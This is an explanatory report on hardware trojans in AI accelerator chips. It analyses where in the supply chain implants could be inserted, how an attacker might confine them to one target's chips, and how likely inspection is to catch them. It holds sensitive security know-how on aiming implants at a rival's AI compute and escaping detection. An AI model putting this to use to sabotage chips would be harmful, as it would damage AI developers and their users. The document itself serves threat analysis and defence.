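# Selective and fleet-wide implants in AI chips, and the risk of harming one's own side

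## How AI chips are made, what a hardware trojan is, and what "selective" means

A hardware trojan, or implant, is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry or package made before the buyer receives the chip. Security researchers have studied trojans since the 2000s, mostly with military, financial and cryptographic equipment in mind. AI has made accelerators an obvious target as well. These are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascends.

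The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the accelerators that American companies design. A saboteur with access to its production lines could reach the machines of almost every large AI developer, possibly including some on the saboteur's own side. Whether anyone could damage a rival's chips without damaging others depends on how companies make, sort and sell chips.

### From design file to data centre

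Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators but rely on foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others, to make them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design company draws a digital layout that fixes the shape of every transistor and connection, then sends the files to the foundry. Design and manufacturing are split because a foundry is expensive. It costs billions of dollars, according to an account by TalTech, the technical university in Tallinn, of its own trojan research.

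Several companies usually work together to design an AI chip. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the supply of AI chips, Google has long worked with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, gets help from Marvell and Alchip. Design teams also buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from outside vendors and depend on commercial design software.

The foundry prints the design on every wafer using a mask set, which is a set of patterned plates made from the layout. A wafer is a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The foundry repeats the same pattern across the wafer, then cuts it into individual pieces called dies. Each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. All dies from one mask set share its layout, whoever ends up owning them.

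Even when products are made at the same foundry, each has its own layout and so its own masks. Altering the masks for one Nvidia product would not alter a Google TPU, even if the same company made both. The manufacturing processes also vary. Epoch AI lists TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, a 5-nanometre process for Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2, and a 3-nanometre process for AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7. The numbers are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

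The dies are then tested. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator die made on these advanced processes has roughly a 50 to 85 per cent chance of passing, depending on its size. In binning, the manufacturer sorts tested dies by speed and by which parts work, so one design is sold as several products. A die with a few dead blocks can go into a cheaper model with those blocks switched off.

In packaging, TSMC mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which companies such as SK Hynix and Micron supply, using a technique called CoWoS. If this step fails, both the die and the memory are scrapped. In 2025 the four American AI chip designers took about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

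The whole sequence takes months. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the logic die, the part that computes, roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. Elsewhere Epoch AI uses 10 weeks for the logic die, with a range of 8 to 14. It counts those 10 weeks from the finished wafer because it works backwards from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC books at that point. The 10 weeks therefore exclude the wafer's time in the foundry, some of which the 16-week estimate evidently includes. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks between the finished wafer and the start of packaging.

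Anyone who tampers with a wafer does so about four months before the chip leaves, and the customer can change in that time. In April 2025, new American export restrictions left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that it had made for China and could no longer sell there. Reuters later reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks Nvidia was probably holding them for Chinese customers until approval came through. But Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres, so the foundry can guess fairly well where those chips will go.

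Nvidia's chips also change hands after shipment. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the last steps to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who combine them with other companies' components and sell the machines on to data centres or cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Huang called the chain "very complicated". SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, treats this complexity as a security concern because no single company can see the whole chain.

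### What a trojan does, and who could plant one

Mark Tehranipoor, who teaches hardware security at the University of Florida, defines a trojan in his lecture *Hardware Trojan* as a malicious addition or modification to existing circuit elements. The payload is what the trojan does when active, and the trigger, if it has one, is the condition that activates it. Trojans without a trigger are always on. A trigger can be something inside the chip, such as a particular value in the data or a count of clock cycles, or a signal from outside. The payload may change what the chip computes, make it wear out early, or leak information. In an AI data centre, that could mean corrupted training runs, machines that keep failing, or stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

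Hardware trojans are harder to deal with than most malicious software for two reasons. Dorschel and colleagues point out that the owner cannot patch them out, because the fault is in the silicon and may stay there for the life of the device. Ordinary testing also tends to miss them, because a chip with a dormant trojan behaves like a healthy one. Testing every possible input is impractical. Tehranipoor estimates that trying all the inputs to a single adder, a small circuit that sums two numbers, would take more than 300 years at 100 million inputs a second.

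Inspecting the inside of a chip destroys it. Inspectors grind or etch the die away and photograph it with an electron microscope, so they can check only a sample of chips. Even then, they may miss a malicious change. Dorschel and colleagues examined published images of chips from four manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28, and in all four they found pairs of standard building blocks that do different jobs but look alike in the images. The problem was markedly worse in the smallest generation. AI accelerators are several generations smaller still, and inspecting them is probably no easier, though the study did not measure this.

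A backdoor is a hardware trojan only if it involves a malicious change to the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, Jason Oberg of the security company Cycuity describes chips that have an open mode for manufacturing and a locked one for customers. An adversary who knows how to reopen the manufacturing mode has a way in without altering the chip, so this kind of backdoor is not a trojan.

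Who could make such a change? There are several positions along the chain.

- **The designer**, which includes a rogue employee, a vendor of ready-made circuit blocks, or a supplier of design software. Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from an Indian think tank, treats design as particularly vulnerable because so much of it comes from outside.
- **A foundry insider**, who could tamper with layout files, masks or the manufacturing process.
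- **A packager**, or someone at a testing or distribution company. Xue, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, give testing and distribution their own attack scenarios, separate from fabrication.
- **A state** that coerces or recruits any of the above. A state has no fixed place in the chain. It borrows someone else's.

An attack can involve more than one of these positions. Tehranipoor's lecture has a table of seven attacker models, which cover every combination of untrusted parties among the block vendor, the chip developer and the foundry. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, ranks how severe the threat of trojan insertion becomes when parties work together. But the type of trojan that Dorschel and colleagues study would need only one person with access to the right files, and the rest of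 the production line would carry the change through without anybody noticing. *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024) summarises work by the microelectronics institute IHP for Germany's federal information security office. That work concluded that manipulation at any sub-step of manufacturing could damage a chip's security or function.

The attacker's position also determines how much they know about where a given chip is going. An employee of the chip designer knows the product, while someone at a shipping warehouse may know the delivery address.

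### What anybody has actually confirmed

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of a trojan inserted at a foundry. In 2024, the Takshashila Institution remarked on a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" of chip backdoors in general.

Researchers at TalTech took the role of a rogue foundry engineer and produced a working chip that leaks data through its power consumption. Computer scientists Todd Austin and Matthew Hicks devised an earlier foundry-stage attack. Communications of the ACM reported that apparently no one had used it outside research, but that nobody could rule out a worker at some plant doing so. These projects show that trojans are physically possible, but not that anyone has inserted one in a commercial accelerator, which is a far larger chip made on a far newer process for a customer that checks the finished chips.

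People also cite real cases of hardware trojans. In 2012 researchers claimed to have found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip whose users include the military. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* raised the possibility that a state had ordered the backdoor, if the claim was correct. No one has publicly proved where it came from, and an access route left by the chip's own designers could look much the same from outside.

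SEMI nevertheless calls trojans a "tangible, not theoretical" threat because they can be inserted at many points and standard tests can miss them. Those reasons are sound, but they show only that somebody could insert one. The Takshashila Institution attributes the lack of confirmed cases to good backdoors being extremely hard to detect. That may well be right, but there would be no confirmed cases whether undetected trojans were widespread or nonexistent, so the lack of cases is poor evidence for either. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect this uncertainty to last. It says that complex manufacturing and a concentrated supply chain make a chip's integrity hard to verify, and that no single countermeasure protects well enough.

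### Two meanings of "selective"

People who talk about a "targeted" hardware attack can mean two quite different things.

An implant is selective in presence if it physically exists only in chips bound for the target, so inspecting anyone else's chip would not reveal it. The attacker must know or control which chips go to whom.

An implant is selective in activation if it is widely present but activates only in the target's machines. The attacker can ignore logistics, but the trigger is harder to design because it has to distinguish the target's machines from everyone else's, possibly years after the attacker last touched the design. The extreme case is a fleet-wide implant, which is present in every unit of a chip product, whoever buys it.

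The two also differ in how likely someone is to find them. Suppose that 5 per cent of a product's chips carry an implant and that inspectors pick 20 at random to destroy and examine. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. With a fleet-wide implant the chance is zero, and any customer who opens a single chip exposes the implant, though they may not recognise it, as with the lookalike building blocks.

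A payload that happens to hurt one victim more than others is not selective in either sense. If every unit of a product carried an implant that made the chip fail sooner under months of continuous full load, a company training very large models would suffer badly, while a university that runs its machines at half capacity might never notice. But the implant would still be in everyone's chips, and it would activate for anyone who worked them hard enough, including the attacker's own side if it started training very large models.

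### Coverage, spillover and own exposure

Selectivity comes in degrees, and three ratios capture them.

- **Coverage** is the share of the target's computing capacity that carries the implant.
- **Spillover** is the share of all implanted capacity that lies outside the target.
- **Own exposure** is the share of the attacker's and its allies' computing capacity that carries the implant.

The three measures have different denominators, which are easy to confuse. Coverage is a share of all the target's chips, own exposure is a share of all the chips on the attacker's side, and spillover is a share of the implanted chips only.

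In an invented example, a target has 100 chips, 60 of them implanted, and another 140 implanted chips have ended up elsewhere. Coverage is 60 per cent, because 60 of the target's 100 chips are implanted. Spillover is 70 per cent, because 140 of the 200 implanted chips are outside the target. These figures do not determine own exposure, because the 140 stray chips could belong to anybody. If the attacker's side owns 400 chips and 50 of the strays are among them, its own exposure is 12.5 per cent, whereas if all 140 went to uninvolved third parties, it is zero.

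Suppose instead that the implant is fleet-wide, in a product that has sold 1,000 units. The target still owns 60 of these, and the attacker's side owns 300.

| | Partial implant | Fleet-wide implant |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted chips in the target | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Implanted chips on the attacker's side | 50 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| Implanted chips with third parties | 90 | 640 |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
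| Spillover | 70% | 94% |
| Own exposure | 12.5% | 75% |

The attacker has gained no coverage, since the target's other 40 chips are a different product. All the extra implants are in other owners' chips. For a fleet-wide implant in one product, spillover is one minus the target's share of that product's capacity, so spillover is high when the target owns a small share of a popular chip.

Real chips vary widely in computing power, so a simple count would treat an old chip as equal to a new one. Serious estimates therefore use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak 8-bit performance. The invented chips above are all identical, so they need no conversion.

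All three ratios count every implant present, whether or not its trigger has fired. Calculating the same ratios only for chips in which the trigger fires may give very different results. If the trigger in the fleet-wide case fires in 54 of the target's 60 implanted chips and, by mistake, in 6 of the other 940, spillover in presence is still 94 per cent, but only 10 per cent of the 60 chips in which it fired are outside the target. The attack is nearly confined to the target even though the implant is not confined at all, and a single figure for "how targeted" the attack is would hide this difference.

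High spillover is familiar from other products, if not from chips. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* describes routers made by ZBT, which other companies resell under many brand names. The security firm VulnCheck found three backdoor-like implants in their firmware, the software stored on the device. The surveillance seemed to be aimed at the Chinese domestic market, yet VulnCheck's scan found 203 exposed devices with one of the implants, in 22 countries. This is only an analogy, since an owner may be able to replace firmware but not the circuits in a chip. Still, an implant in a widely sold chip would also spread wherever the product was sold.

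### The argument from self-harm

All this matters because of a reassuring argument that no sensible attacker would sabotage AI chips at the source. The argument has four premises.

1. The attacker cannot confine the implant to the target.
2. The attacker's own side uses the same chips.
3. Carrying the implant harms that side.
4. The attacker cares enough about that harm to hold back.

If all four are true, the attacker holds back. The argument needs every one of them, and that makes it more fragile than it sounds. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8 to the power of 4, or about 41 per cent. (The 80 per cent is purely for illustration, and the premises are surely not independent.)

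"Confine" in the first premise covers both meanings of selectivity. An attacker may be unable to keep the implant out of other people's chips but still able to keep it dormant in them. The first premise is then true of the implant's presence but not of its activation, and the argument depends on the third premise, specifically on whether a dormant implant harms a side that merely carries it. The second premise is about the attacker's own exposure, which somebody could in principle estimate from sales and ownership data. The fourth is about motive, and whether it holds may differ between a government with data centres to protect and a single aggrieved engineer.

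A failed premise removes one reason for restraint, the fear of blowback, which is harm that an implant causes to the side that planted it. An attacker without that fear may still lack access to the foundry or fear being caught, so a failed premise does not mean that anyone will attack.

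## Choosing targets at the design, mask and wafer stages

The easiest way to implant an AI chip is to alter its design before manufacturing. The attacker changes only one file, but the change goes into every chip the production line makes, which is a drawback if the attacker has one victim in mind. To implant only some of the chips, the attacker has to run two versions of the product side by side, interfere with particular wafers, or tamper with production at only one factory.

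### Why an early change reaches every chip

If an outside vendor hides a trojan in a circuit block that it licenses to a chip designer, the design team copies the trojan into the layout with the block, and the masks print it on every die. If the vendor licenses the same block to five customers, the trojan ends up in all five customers' chips, so spillover could be even higher than for a fleet-wide implant in a single product.

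*Hardware Trojans I* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, contrasts trojans in licensed design blocks with trojans in the finished layout. A trojan in a licensed block is by definition in every copy of the chip, but an attacker can put a layout trojan into only some copies. Defenders then have to check every chip, because one clean chip is little evidence that the others are clean. The same slides later call it reasonable to assume that attackers will not target a subset because masks cost too much, so whether the attack is practical depends on that cost.

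NIST ranks trojan threats from 0 to 10. A threat scores 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who fits the design blocks together) all work together. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, though the scores show only the order of the threats. NIST reasons that designers know the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, while manufacturers have to squeeze extra circuitry into a finished layout. This is a problem for a selective attacker, because designers are in the best position to hide a trojan but, when many companies buy the chip, in the worst position to aim it.

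Reaching a subset is also easier than reaching a target. A mask for a small chip often carries several copies of the same pattern side by side, and an attacker could alter just one of them. With ten copies on the mask, a tenth of the dies on every wafer would carry the implant, scattered evenly through the whole product. Every customer would get about the same proportion. Coverage and own exposure would both fall to a tenth of their fleet-wide values, and spillover would not change at all. (The largest accelerator dies nearly fill the area that a mask can print at once, so there is no room for a second copy anyway.)

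### A second set of masks

To limit the implant to the target's chips, the attacker could have the foundry make a second, altered version of the masks and use it only for the target's wafers.

Duplicate masks are normal in high-volume production. *Duplicate Reticles Management System*, by Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, describes how the foundry GlobalFoundries handles them ("reticle" is another word for a mask). Duplicates keep production going if a mask is badly damaged, and they let several batches of wafers run at once. GlobalFoundries dedicates each duplicate to its own group of exposure tools, the machines that project the pattern onto the wafer. If TSMC works in a similar way, a second copy of a mask would not look suspicious, and an attacker who altered one duplicate would implant only the wafers that passed through its group of machines. But GlobalFoundries does this to protect capacity,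 and the choice of machine for a wafer presumably doesn't depend on who will buy the chips.

Public figures for mask costs are old or unreliable. Baas's *Photomasks*, a set of teaching slides from the University of California, Davis, gives 2016 figures from AMD's technology chief: about $2 million for a mask set at 28 nanometres, $4 million at 14 or 16, and $8 to $10 million at 7. For 3 nanometres, PatentPC's *Chip Manufacturing Costs in 2025-2030* gives $30 to $50 million, but this is a marketing blog, and its figure is reliable to an order of magnitude at most. The rise is at least plausible, since a panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* called masks a significant extra cost when chipmakers move more layers to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which they use for the finest patterns.

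Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* cites an estimate from the consultancy IBS that a 3-nanometre wafer costs around $20,000. If the blog's figure is roughly right, a full mask set costs as much as 1,500 to 2,500 wafers. If each wafer yields 40 good dies, 2,500 wafers would supply 100,000 single-die accelerators, so the extra masks could cost as much as all the wafers for one large cluster. A state that wanted to cripple a rival's AI programme could easily afford the extra masks.

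The attacker may not need a full mask set either, since an implant that changes only a few layers needs only those masks remade. Large orders also spread the cost of masks. Silicon Semiconductor noted years ago that a mask set adds little to the cost of each wafer once the foundry has printed a few thousand wafers with it. UNM's cost argument is therefore weak if the attacker is a state, but stronger if the attacker is a lone engineer, who would have to get somebody else to approve the order.

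The foundry makes a chip's masks before the first production wafer and keeps using them while the product sells. When it makes them, it knows the chip's designer and the product, but for an Nvidia GPU it may not know who will eventually own most of the units. Altered masks therefore do not target a particular buyer by themselves, and someone has to steer the wafers made with them to that buyer later.

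Dorschel and colleagues point out that a fleet-wide implant needs only one person with access to the files. A selective implant needs someone to order the altered masks, someone to schedule the wafers, and some way to stop anybody from comparing the two versions. One well-placed manager might be able to do all this, but a small group seems more likely. The work would also leave records. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protecting layout files against tampering and keeping traceable logs of every change, and it would be hard to explain in such a log why two versions of one layout were in use at once.

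### Altering chosen wafers

An attacker could also change how the foundry processes particular wafers. This needs no new masks, so the direct cost is small.

However, the masks fix the shape of the circuit, so changing only the processing gives an attacker little control over the effect. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues discussed an earlier proposal by Shiyanovskii and colleagues to make chips age faster by changing the concentration of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical behaviour. Becker and colleagues thought this had limited use because the attacker can hardly predict when the chips will fail and can do little except disable them. That might be enough for an attacker who wants a rival's cluster to keep breaking down, but it would not help with stealing model weights. Weakened dies may also perform worse in testing,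 in which case the manufacturer would scrap them or sell them as a cheaper product.

To implant 60,000 of the target's 100,000 accelerators at 40 good dies per wafer, the attacker has to alter 1,500 wafers. The attacker would also have to recruit or fool the engineers who run the process step and whoever monitors the results. Dorschel and colleagues left changes to wafer processing out of their study partly because such changes often require noticeable departures from standard practice or more collusion.

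At this stage, about four months before the accelerator ships, the foundry knows who ordered the wafers. For a shared chip, that is the designer, which may have customers in mind but can still change them. With export versions of a shared chip, even the final product may not be settled until later. Once the foundry has cut up the wafers, implanted dies can mix with clean ones. Unless someone tracks the implanted dies through testing and packaging, the attacker ends up with a subset of chips that isn't tied to any particular customer.

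### One fab among several

A foundry may make the same product at more than one site. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* lists TSMC's fabs (chip factories) in Arizona among the expansions that need more EUV capacity to meet high-volume goals. An attacker with access to one site could put implants only in the chips made there. This would add almost no cost, and only local staff would have to know.

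This helps the attacker hit a target only if specific customers get their chips from specific sites. That might happen if, for example, a government told its agencies to buy domestically made chips. Otherwise, the chip designer can pool the output of all its sites, and the implanted chips could go to any customer. There is little public evidence that chip designers assign customers to sites.

Choosing which site to compromise may be more useful to an attacker for sparing its own side than for hitting a particular target. The attacker does not need to know where the target's chips come from, as long as it buys its own from a site it left clean. This would reduce its own exposure, though the implant would still spread among third parties. The attacker would need a clean site with enough capacity and a believable reason for insisting on it.

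### What researchers have tested

Becker and colleagues showed that a layout trojan can work without added circuitry or changed wires. They altered the doping of a few existing transistors, so only the doping masks differed from the originals. They tried this on an encryption component with protection against eavesdropping and on a circuit derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. A working generator of this type produces 128-bit numbers that are practically impossible to guess. The altered version left only *n* unpredictable bits, with *n* chosen by the attacker, so the chance of a correct guess rose from 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> to 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. If *n* were 32, that would be about 1 in 4 billion, and a computer could easily try every possibility. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's tests for randomness. Becker and colleagues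 examined whether the change would work and escape notice, but not whether a foundry could confine it to some wafers.

TalTech's leaking chip went further, because a commercial foundry manufactured it, using a 65-nanometre process, in March 2021. *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits* (Perez, 2023) describes the project, which Perez carried out with Samuel Pagliarini. The chip had four encryption circuits, each with a trojan that leaked the secret key through small steps in power consumption. The researchers tested 25 packaged samples in July 2021. All 25 worked normally, and the trojans leaked the keys as intended, although in the fastest circuit the power steps were less than a third of the planned size.

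Perez and Pagliarini added a trojan to a chip's layout in 1 hour and 11 minutes of computing, compared with more than 7 hours to rebuild the layout from scratch. Speed matters because a rogue engineer may have the file only briefly before it goes to the mask makers. In their scenario, the engineer has no information about the design beyond the layout file, which does not show who will buy the chip. All 25 samples came from the same altered layout, so the trojan was in effect a fleet-wide implant on a small scale.

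Dorschel and colleagues built on this kind of work, using the lookalike building blocks they had found in microscope images. They laid out Ibex, a small processor core, at 65 and 28 nanometres. Swapping three blocks in the 65-nanometre layout and two in the 28-nanometre layout made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They never had these chips manufactured, but they could work out how the altered chips would look to an inspector because other researchers had already published images of nearly all the same blocks. This study did not cover selective insertion either.

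There is good evidence that an insider at a foundry could put an implant in every chip of a product, at least on older processes and much smaller chips. None of these researchers tried to put one in only some of the chips in a run. A foundry could probably do this, judging by how factories work.

### The odds of catching a partial implant

In the earlier example, with an implant in 5 per cent of a product's chips, inspectors who opened 20 at random would have about a 36 per cent chance of finding no implants, even with a method that never misses one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would have to destroy 59 chips.

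| Share of chips with the implant | Chance that 20 inspected chips are all clean | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 60% | about 1 in 90 million | 4 |

Twenty chips, or even 299, is not many for a company that sells millions. The obstacles are the labour and equipment each chip requires, and the need for a reason to start.

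The share in the first column depends on who is sampling the chips. Nvidia or TSMC would sample from all chips of that product, of which perhaps 5 per cent carry the implant. The target would sample from its own machines. If the attack went well and 60 per cent of the target's chips carry the implant, opening just four gives it a better than 95 per cent chance of finding one that does. A well-aimed implant is therefore hard for the manufacturer and other customers to find, but very easy for the victim to find if it looks and can recognise the implant.

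This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every implant in the chips they open. If they recognise an implant only half the time, the chance that they find nothing in 20 chips rises from 36 to about 60 per cent. The most similar lookalike blocks are almost impossible to tell apart in the images, so opening more chips does not help. Dorschel and colleagues found a remedy for this type of trojan. They barred nine types of lookalike block from their 28-nanometre design, so that any lookalike an attacker swapped in would stand out. The chip needed only 0.013 per cent more area and 0.022 per cent more power. But this remedy would not expose Becker and colleagues' altered doping, which ordinary images do not usually reveal.

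Partial insertion has a drawback for the attacker, because it leaves clean chips for comparison. If every unit carries the implant, defenders may have no "golden chip", a chip they know to be good. When only some units carry it, UNM suggests that comparing how chips respond to the same tests may separate the two groups. Testers can measure power, speed and heat without destroying anything, so they can check every chip instead of relying on a sample.

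Healthy chips also differ from each other, and this variation can hide a trojan. Perez estimated that the trojans raised each encryption circuit's leakage, the power it draws when idle, by about 3 to 4 microwatts. In all four circuits, leakage naturally varied by more than that across the 25 finished chips, with the spread ranging from about 7 microwatts in one circuit to 108 in another. As a rule of thumb, Becker and colleagues say such measurements typically miss trojans smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the chip. Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator has over 140 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). A ten-thousandth of that is over 14 million transistors, and a trojan could use far fewer.

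Averaging measurements over thousands of chips would smooth out much of the random variation. Two customers who pooled their measurements might notice that one fleet drew slightly more power than the other, although batches of chips also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering. Comparing chips therefore gives defenders an advantage against implants present in only some of them, but it probably wouldn't be decisive against a small trojan in a very large chip.

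### Chips designed for one company

Almost all the attacker's difficulties so far arise because many companies buy the same chip. They mostly disappear when a company designs an accelerator for its own data centres. The masks for a Google TPU, an Amazon Trainium or a Microsoft Maia identify the owner before the foundry prints a wafer, so a fleet-wide implant is already selective in presence. The attacker doesn't need to make a second set of masks or follow wafers around the factory, and one person with access to the files may be enough.

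With a custom AI chip, even a trojan in the design targets one company, unless it is in a block that other chips also use. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom and Marvell together have roughly 95 per cent of the market for co-designing these chips. An insider on one of their projects would know from the start which company the chip was for.

Google would have the most to lose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), or a little under 80 per cent of Google's computing capacity. If the rest of Google's capacity is about 1 million H100e, that range puts the TPU share between 76 and 82 per cent.

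An implant in every TPU would therefore reach nearly four-fifths of Google's capacity with very little spillover. But TPUs come in several generations, each with its own masks. An attacker who altered one generation would reach only that generation's share of capacity, which shrinks as Google installs newer chips.

The other big companies rely less on their own designs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied most of the AI computing capacity of each of the other large American cloud companies and Meta, so an implant in every Trainium chip would cover less than half of Amazon's capacity. An implant in Microsoft's Maia chips would affect only Microsoft, but very little of its capacity. The first Maia chip never ran AI services at scale, according to Tom's Hardware, and Microsoft deployed the Maia 200 only in January 2026. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's and Meta's own chips out of its ownership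 estimates, noting that both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

The first premise of the argument from self-harm, that a fleet-wide implant would also end up in the attacker's own machines, is close to false for these chips. An attacker who owns no TPUs can sabotage all of Google's without putting an implant in any of its own machines.

The exception may weaken over time. Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's, but it plans to revisit this because Broadcom intends to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Once those sales begin, TPUs made from the same masks will have different owners. Outside companies also rent these chips, so an implant may ruin a renter's work rather than the owner's.

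## Choosing targets during binning, packaging and shipment

An attacker who cannot tell from the masks who will own a chip can wait until after the wafer is made to choose targets. Each later step brings the chip closer to a named buyer, and by the time it ships, the box carries the data centre's address. But later steps handle fewer chips at a time. An attacker also cannot redraw transistors on a finished wafer, so late tampering mostly relies on added or swapped parts, which an inspector is more likely to recognise.

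### How fuses turn one die into several products

The main die in Nvidia's Hopper generation, the GH100, has 144 streaming multiprocessors (the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic), according to Nvidia's H100 white paper. The standard server version of the H100 uses 132 of them, so a die with a dozen dead blocks can still become a flagship product. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA H100 CNX* lists 14,592 arithmetic units for a less common card that uses the same die, compared with 16,896 in the server version. That works out to 114 blocks.

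Manufacturers can fix such choices with fuses, tiny links on the die that a factory can change only once. Together the fuses store numbers that hardware and software can read later. Documentation for the Linux kernel (2014) describes the fuses in Nvidia's Tegra chips, which go into phones and other devices, as holding "write once data programmed at the factory". Nvidia owns patents by Diamond (2014) and by Van Dyke, Montrym and colleagues on configuring a die around its defects. A patent doesn't prove that a company uses the method, but Nvidia sells partly disabled dies, so it must use something similar.

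Switching off a faulty block during binning leaves it physically in the chip. *Defective Chip Processing Method*, a patent document, explains that voltage still reaches the whole chip after such a downgrade, which wastes power, and proposes physically cutting the faulty part away instead. An implant added at the wafer stage therefore stays in the die through ordinary binning, whichever product the die becomes, and an inspector could in principle find it in any of those products. The implant may not be able to do anything in a product where its block is switched off, but whether that block is switched off depends on where the faults fell.

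Someone who controls only the fuses cannot add circuitry, but a dishonest test engineer could set them wrongly, perhaps by leaving one customer's chips in the open manufacturing mode that Oberg described. The fuses are more useful for targeting if the chip already carries an implant from an earlier stage. A fleet-wide implant, present in every GH100, could activate selectively in only one product, provided it could read the chip's product identity.

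### Where a marked wafer ends up

Suppose an attacker has altered one wafer that yields 40 good dies, and the target buys a tenth of the product. If the dies mix thoroughly with others before sale, the target gets four of them on average and other customers get 36. The chance that the target gets at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 98.5 per cent. The attacker is therefore almost certain to hit both the target and other customers.

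The dies may instead travel together through testing and packaging and go to one buyer. The target then has a 10 per cent chance of getting all 40 and a 90 per cent chance of getting none. The average is still four, but the outcome is much less predictable. Real shipments probably fall somewhere in between.

Binning first sorts a wafer's dies into different products. This hurts an attacker whose target buys only one of those products, because marked dies that go into the others won't reach the target. Binning helps the attacker if the target is the main customer for one product and the attacker can steer marked dies into that product's bin.

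To steer the dies, the attacker has to know which ones are marked. Nvidia's driver code for Tegra chips lists fuses that record the factory, the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. The code does not cover data-centre GPUs, but a manufacturer has good reason to keep such records for any expensive chip, at least to trace faults. These records would help an investigator at least as much as an attacker. Ordinary software can read the fuses on a Tegra chip. If data-centre GPUs work the same way, an investigator who found one implant could identify the chip's wafer and then every other chip cut from it.

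### Export versions as a label for China

Because of American export rules, Nvidia began making weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers in late 2022. These versions were the closest thing to a bin meant for one country. Epoch AI estimates that they made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip sales while they were legal. An implant confined to them would seem to be aimed at China.

Whether an attacker could confine an implant to export-compliant chips such as the H20 depends on whether those chips share a die with the unrestricted ones. The best evidence for the H20 comes from device IDs, the numbers by which software recognises a card. Green's *gpu/cuda* (2026), a patch for an open-source networking toolkit, combines a public ID database with Nvidia's driver source to produce a list that groups the H20 with the H100 and H200 under the name GH100. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips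 to China?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, also states that the H100 and H200 each contain one GH100 die. Green's list is weaker evidence than a teardown, but the H20's known specifications are consistent with it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reported a benchmark entry showing 78 of 144 blocks active.

The evidence that the two older chips, the A800 and H800, shared dies with the A100 and H100 is more circumstantial. According to Data Center Dynamics, Nvidia cut the A800's chip-to-chip connection from the A100's 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and declined to say exactly how the H800 differed from the H100. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the A800's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU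 created because of US export controls* quoted the analyst Wayne Lam, who thought the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100". Shared dies are by far the most likely explanation, because a new die would have needed new masks, and Nvidia could probably make the change with a few fuses instead.

| | A800 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | October 2022 | Late 2022 | February 2024 |
| Banned | October 2023 | October 2023 | April 2025 |
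| Unrestricted relative | A100 | H100 | H100, H200 |
| Main known restriction | Slower connection between chips | Slower connection between chips | Far fewer active blocks |
| Shared die? | Probable | Probable | Well supported, though not by a public teardown |
| Latest point at which they diverge (inferred) | Final configuration | Final configuration | Packaging |

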